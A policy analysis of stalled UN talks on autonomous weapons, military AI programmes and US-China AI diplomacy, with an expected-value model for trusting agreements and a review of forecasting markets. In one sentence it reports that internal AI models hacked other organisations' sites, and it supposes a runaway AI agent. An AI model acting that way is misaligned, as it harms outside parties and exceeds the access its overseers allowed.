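Russia would have had little reason to keep diplomats up until four in the morning over one verb if it thought the mandate meaningless. It evidently believed that agreeing to "negotiate" would make a treaty harder to refuse later.

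### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States both argue that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Nations meet at UN for killer robot talks as regulation lags* (2025) said autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones.

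The existing law does apply, and a drone that recognises a tank may well be more accurate than an artillery shell. But the law relies on a person to judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. If a commander launches a drone that picks its target an hour later, a school bus may have arrived in the meantime. Supporters of new rules want to settle how long and how widely such a weapon may search, and whether it may ever target people. Under Russia's position, each army would answer these questions for itself, so outsiders would have no common standard for judging compliance.

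China has been less obstructive in Geneva, but its support for a ban is narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 paper it proposed to prohibit only weapons that were lethal, free of human intervention throughout their use, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. This definition excludes any weapon with an off switch, so the ban would cover only weapons that few armies would want.

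### What armed forces did in the meantime

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Production and software problems seem to have caused the shortfall, so a slower weapons programme is not by itself evidence of restraint. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included about $13 billion for autonomous systems.

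In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to make its AI contracts allow any lawful use. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic the next month because the company refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million, more than any government is known to have given up for a declaration on military AI.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that, according to a memo of 30 November, nine days after the Geneva agreement, the Pentagon aims to have the command operating by 1 October 2027. On that date, the UN experts will still have more than a year of their mandate left.

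China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms. Its army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Russia announced in late 2025 that it had formed a separate branch for unmanned systems. Ukrainian intelligence has taken apart Russian drones and found onboard computers that could help them select targets. Reuters reported that, by the November conference, alarm was growing over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

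Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the American policy, warned after A Coruña that the negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The programmes above support that warning and suggest why opposition has hardened, since a ban could now outlaw weapons that armies already use.

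### Did a declaration change a weapon, a budget or a doctrine?

No public case is clear. Britain comes closest, because its defence ministry issued detailed rules in November 2024 on how staff should manage the risks of AI. But those rules implement a policy that Britain published in June 2022, eight months before the first REAIM summit. The American directive also came before the declaration that resembles it.

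No government has publicly cited one of these texts as its reason for cancelling an autonomous weapon, cutting a budget or tightening its doctrine. The texts could still have had effects that outsiders can't see. A military lawyer, for example, might have used the Political Declaration to insist on another round of tests.

The convention has produced that kind of change before. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before the weapons had spread, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn. Blinding lasers were fairly easy to give up because no army depended on them. Autonomous drones are much more useful, and a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

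| Announcement | Level at 12 months | Level at 24 months | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | 2 | 2 | An expert commission, then the Seoul text |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 2 | 2 | Working groups, which seem to have stopped meeting |
| UN mandate to draft elements, November 2023 | 1 | 1, later 2 | Meetings and drafts, but no agreed text until September 2026 |
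| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | 2 | 2 | UN resolutions and the A Coruña text |

The A Coruña text and the new UN mandate are too recent to score. So is the reported understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions. Scott Bessent announced it on 20 November, hours before the final bargaining in Geneva, where it seems to have made no difference.

### What the new mandate must produce

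The experts will reach level 1 by meeting in 2027. Another list of elements should not raise them to level 2, because they already produced one in September. By the end of 2028 they need an instrument with a settled legal status and at least one rule that a weapon now in use or development would break, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Restating existing law would not be enough, even in a binding protocol.

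| Date | What to look for |
|---|---|
| First session of 2027 | The experts adopt an agenda and start from a draft that contains prohibitions |
| 21 November 2027 | A published draft names a weapon or practice that states must give up |
| 21 November 2028 | The parties adopt the instrument and settle whether it is binding, which would be level 2 |
| After adoption | A state withdraws or alters a weapon, or publishes stricter rules for its use, which would be level 3 |

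The first test matters because Russia held up the November conference by blocking its agenda. If it does so again in 2027, supporters will have to decide whether to wait. Under the convention, a majority of the parties (65 states) can call a conference on a new protocol, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 70 in favour of negotiations. But the conference would probably still have to adopt the protocol by consensus, so Russia could block it there.

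Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove the veto and let them agree on stricter rules. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and the United States later supplied Ukraine with both landmines and cluster munitions. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could change what its members buy, and perhaps make the weapons less respectable elsewhere. It would be weak evidence of a thaw between the major military powers unless at least one of them joined.

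## How much to commit before an agreement has proved itself

The UN experts have until late 2028 to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, and the US-China incident channel may not carry a real warning before then. Governments, companies and funders have to plan sooner, so they must decide how much to commit to agreements that could turn out to be false thaws.

### What each mistake costs

Trusting a false thaw wastes money, time and leverage, while ignoring a real one may lose a chance that doesn't return.

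| | Trusting a false thaw | Ignoring a real one |
|---|---|---|
| **Government** | Washington sells China better AI chips in return for a promise to hold back dangerous models, and China releases the models anyway | Washington never staffs the incident channel, and mistakes a runaway Chinese AI agent for an attack |
| **Company** | A developer delays a model because it expects an agreed slowdown, and its rivals carry on | A developer builds data centres that inspectors can't monitor, and has to refit them when a treaty arrives |
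| **Funder** | A foundation pays for a research centre to support an official dialogue that meets once | A foundation drops unofficial talks after a bad year, and the experts have lost touch by the time governments want their advice |

A company's loss from pausing depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies paused training on new models but largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. Both say they favour a coordinated slowdown, yet neither adopted a formal pause while waiting for one. A short pause that a company can end itself is much easier to bear than an open-ended one that depends on the US and Chinese governments.

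It is hard for funders to know when to give up. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has held unofficial talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing for seven years. Ryan Hass, who takes part, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that some meetings seemed to make no progress, and then the talks suddenly became more productive. A funder who judged them by one quiet year could have stopped too early. But organisers can always use this argument to excuse a lack of progress, because funders can't tell during a quiet year whether a better one will follow.

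Some steps are worth taking even if the other side does nothing. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might want to publish its research on controlling AI whether or not China reciprocates, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open models that people use everywhere. If that is right, the United States would lose nothing by publishing during a false thaw. The argument is weaker for methods that would also make Chinese models more capable.

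### The threshold for committing

Let C be the net loss from committing if the thaw is false, and G the net gain if it is real. Both are measured against not committing at all. If p is the probability that the thaw is real, committing is worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)C

Committing at once has a positive expected value when p, the probability that the agreement holds, is greater than C/(C + G), where G is the gain if it holds and C is the loss if it fails. If C is 4 and G is 6, the threshold is 40 per cent. At a probability of 30 per cent, the expected value is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.0. All the numbers in this example are assumed, to keep the arithmetic easy.

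The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to G, so a government can reasonably trust a rival with one thing and not another. If the thaw is false, the government might lose only 0.5 by staffing an incident channel. With G still at 6, that puts the threshold at about 8 per cent. It might lose 18 by selling advanced chips, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. A government that sees a 30 per cent chance of a real thaw should therefore staff the channel and keep the chip controls.

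### Paying for a test first

A government can usually run a pilot before deciding whether to commit. Suppose the government with C at 4 and G at 6 gives up 0.5 to run one, such as an exercise in which each side reports a simulated accident. Real thaws pass 80 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent. The government commits only after a pass, and the delay reduces its gain from 6 to 5.

| Outcome, starting from a 30% chance that the thaw is real | Probability | Result | Contribution |
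|---|---|---|---|
| Real thaw passes | 24% | +5 | +1.20 |
| Real thaw fails | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| False thaw passes | 14% | −4 | −0.56 |
| False thaw fails | 56% | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the pilot | 100% | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.14** |

Staged commitment has an expected value of +0.14, compared with −1.0 for committing at once and 0 for doing nothing. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability of a real thaw from 30 to 63 per cent, well above the new threshold of 44 per cent. The threshold is higher than before because the gain has shrunk.

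The margin is thin and depends on how hard the test is to fake. If 25 per cent of false thaws passed the test, the pilot would only break even. If half of them passed, it would be worth −0.7. A friendly meeting that both sides would have held anyway is therefore a poor pilot, even if it is easy to arrange.

On these numbers, a pilot is the best choice when the starting probability is between about 27 and 52 per cent. Below that range the government should do nothing, and above it the government should commit at once.

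### Closing windows and irreversible steps

Now suppose that waiting for the test cuts the gain to 4 because the opportunity is fading. At a probability of 30 per cent, the pilot is worth −0.10, and the government should refuse. At 50 per cent, the pilot is worth +0.7, but committing at once is worth +1.0. Under a deadline, a sceptical government therefore has more reason to refuse, and a more hopeful one has more reason to commit immediately.

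An insincere government has a reason to invent deadlines that rush the other side into committing. A negotiator's "last chance" may not be a real constraint in the way an election is, so it helps to ask who controls the date. Some opportunities do pass, though. When George H. W. Bush paused to review policy towards Gorbachev in 1989, the Soviet Union had less than three years left.

Irreversible steps require more caution. If a false thaw would lose the government 10 instead of 4, the threshold for committing at once rises to 62.5 per cent, and the threshold after a delay that reduces the gain to 5 is 67 per cent. A pass in the pilot raises the probability only to 63 per cent, below that second threshold, so the government should still hold back, and it has wasted 0.5 on a test that could not change its decision. A second, independent pass would raise the probability to 87 per cent but would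 take more time.

Sometimes the government can make the step reversible instead. It could let Chinese companies rent computing power in American data centres, because it can cut off their access later, and keep refusing to sell them the chips, which it can't take back. It should also check that the pilot is reversible, because a joint test that exposes a model's weaknesses reveals information that can't be taken back.

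### Are talks worth having if they produce no agreement?

Talks can serve as a cheap pilot, but American specialists disagree about what they achieve when no agreement follows.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Washington to test the opening in September 2026. It expected no treaty and proposed five results: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group with a set meeting date, a joint declaration on sharing safety research, and a joint statement by the presidents. Of these, the September announcements included only the emergency line and a month for the next exchange.

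The think tank sees "little downside" in trying. Its evidence is mostly about the danger, including the hacking incidents and a letter on slowing AI development signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. This supports taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that talks reduce it.

Another argument for talks is that they provide information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that talking is how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument holds even if Beijing is insincere. But Chu also mentioned learning how to exploit Chinese vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials who expect that will send people who reveal little.

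Hass and R. David Edelman, another participant in the Brookings talks, put more weight on contact. Edelman said unofficial meetings let experts explore ideas that governments can later disown. Both men have worked in government and know the talks first-hand, but they have an interest in defending them. In their conversation, they named no government decision that seven years of meetings had changed, although deniability would make any such change hard to document.

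Hass called the official 2024 Geneva talks "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations. If he is right, the preparations for a meeting give observers some indication of how it will go. A week before the September 2026 summit, the AI dialogue's timing, participants and agenda were still unsettled, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

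*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes talks without bargaining. Technical experts would share ways of testing and controlling models, and neither government would make its own safety measures depend on the other's. This removes most of the loss from a false thaw, because neither government gives anything up in return for a promise. It also limits the gain, since each government does only what it already thinks sensible. The proposal follows the example of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which scored 0 for follow-through.

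In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) calls the May summit in Beijing a "maintenance check" and advises Washington to judge commitments by actions. Harding compares the two governments' accounts and notes that most of the American chief executives who travelled with Trump came home with nothing new. This is useful evidence about summit promises in general, but the paper barely discusses AI. Harding sets no date or standard for deciding whether China has kept a promise, and doesn't consider what Washington would lose by ignoring a sincere offer.

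The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking but signing nothing, arguing that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage for governments to measure. That objection is stronger for agreements on existing models than for limits on training, because inspectors can count the chips used in training.

History doesn't settle the dispute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, American-Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within nine months. This could mean that talks are useless until a crisis frightens leaders, but diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they already understood the main disagreements when their leaders wanted a deal.

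None of these specialists measured whether fruitless talks make a later agreement more likely. The case for holding such talks is mainly that they require little of governments, which is enough to justify spending some officials' time on them but not making a concession on chips.

### What forecasters expect

On 23 September 2026, *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quoted a former Trump administration official who had told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI." Within three days, the two leaders had agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Whether the official was wrong depends on what counts as a deal, and so does whether a forecast is right.

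Since March 2024, volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus have estimated the probability that the US and China will both join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). The part of the question covering 2025 resolved as no. In August 2025 the forecast, based on 22 forecasters, was 16 per cent by 2030 and 25 per cent by 2035.

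Metaculus forecasters thought stricter limits were unlikely. In October 2025 they gave a 5 per cent chance that the US and China would have a formal, verifiable treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people in all areas) by the end of 2030. In June 2026 they gave a 9 per cent chance that the two countries would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. They were more hopeful about larger groups, and in July 2026 gave a 35 per cent chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new AI safety organisation before 2029.

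Small changes in wording can change these forecasts a lot. Around January 2025, Metaculus gave a 20 per cent chance that the two countries would be "party to" an AI treaty by 2030. The forecast was 35 per cent on a nearly identical Metaculus question about whether they would have "signed" one. Signing is easier than joining, but only 19 people forecast on the second question, so part of the gap may come from who happened to answer.

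Betting markets can be even less informative. On 13 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* showed a 47 per cent chance that the Trump administration would announce an AI safety channel by 22 May, with only $151 traded. After the summit, with about $10,000 traded, it showed 6 per cent. The chance of relief from AI export controls fell from 53 to 10 per cent. Struct's *Will Trump announce AI export control relief* records final trades at about 0.1 per cent.

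### How a cosmetic deal counts as a success

Under the rules of the AI channel bet, reproduced in Struct's *Will Trump announce a US China AI safety channel*, an announcement of a channel, a dialogue or any other formal mechanism counted "regardless of whether or when the announced action goes into effect". If the bet had still been open in September, it would have paid out for a channel with no announced staff, threshold or procedure.

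On 30 May 2025 Good Judgment Open (2025), another forecasting site, asked when the United States and China would reach a trade agreement, and counted a joint statement as an agreement. The question resolved as "yes" on 11 June. By October both governments had announced new export controls, which they suspended only under another truce. The forecasters who expected a quick deal were right, but they had not forecast whether it would last.

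Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 60 per cent chance of an AI agreement being announced, and that one announcement in five leads to a change in conduct. The probability to compare with the 40 per cent threshold is the chance that the thaw is real once governments have announced it, which is 20 per cent. A forecasting question worded loosely enough to count any announcement should stand at 60 per cent, and a reader who used that figure instead would wrongly commit.

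Stricter wording in a forecasting question helps, but the question can still count a cosmetic agreement. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) requires a joint document that names a specific shared test by the end of 2027, and excludes a vague agreement to "work toward safety". The page shows 25 per cent, but nobody has traded, and the accompanying automated forecast is 7 per cent. The question would still count a document that neither government ever used. Another Manifold question, about an AI treaty in 2026, counts only legally binding texts signed by at least three countries. That excludes the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but not a binding treaty that requires almost nothing.

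A more useful question would name the conduct, the date and who must confirm it. The level 3 test for the incident channel would qualify because it requires both governments to confirm a real warning by 26 September 2028. Even then, a "no" could mean that no serious accident had happened, so forecasters would need a second question about whether one had.
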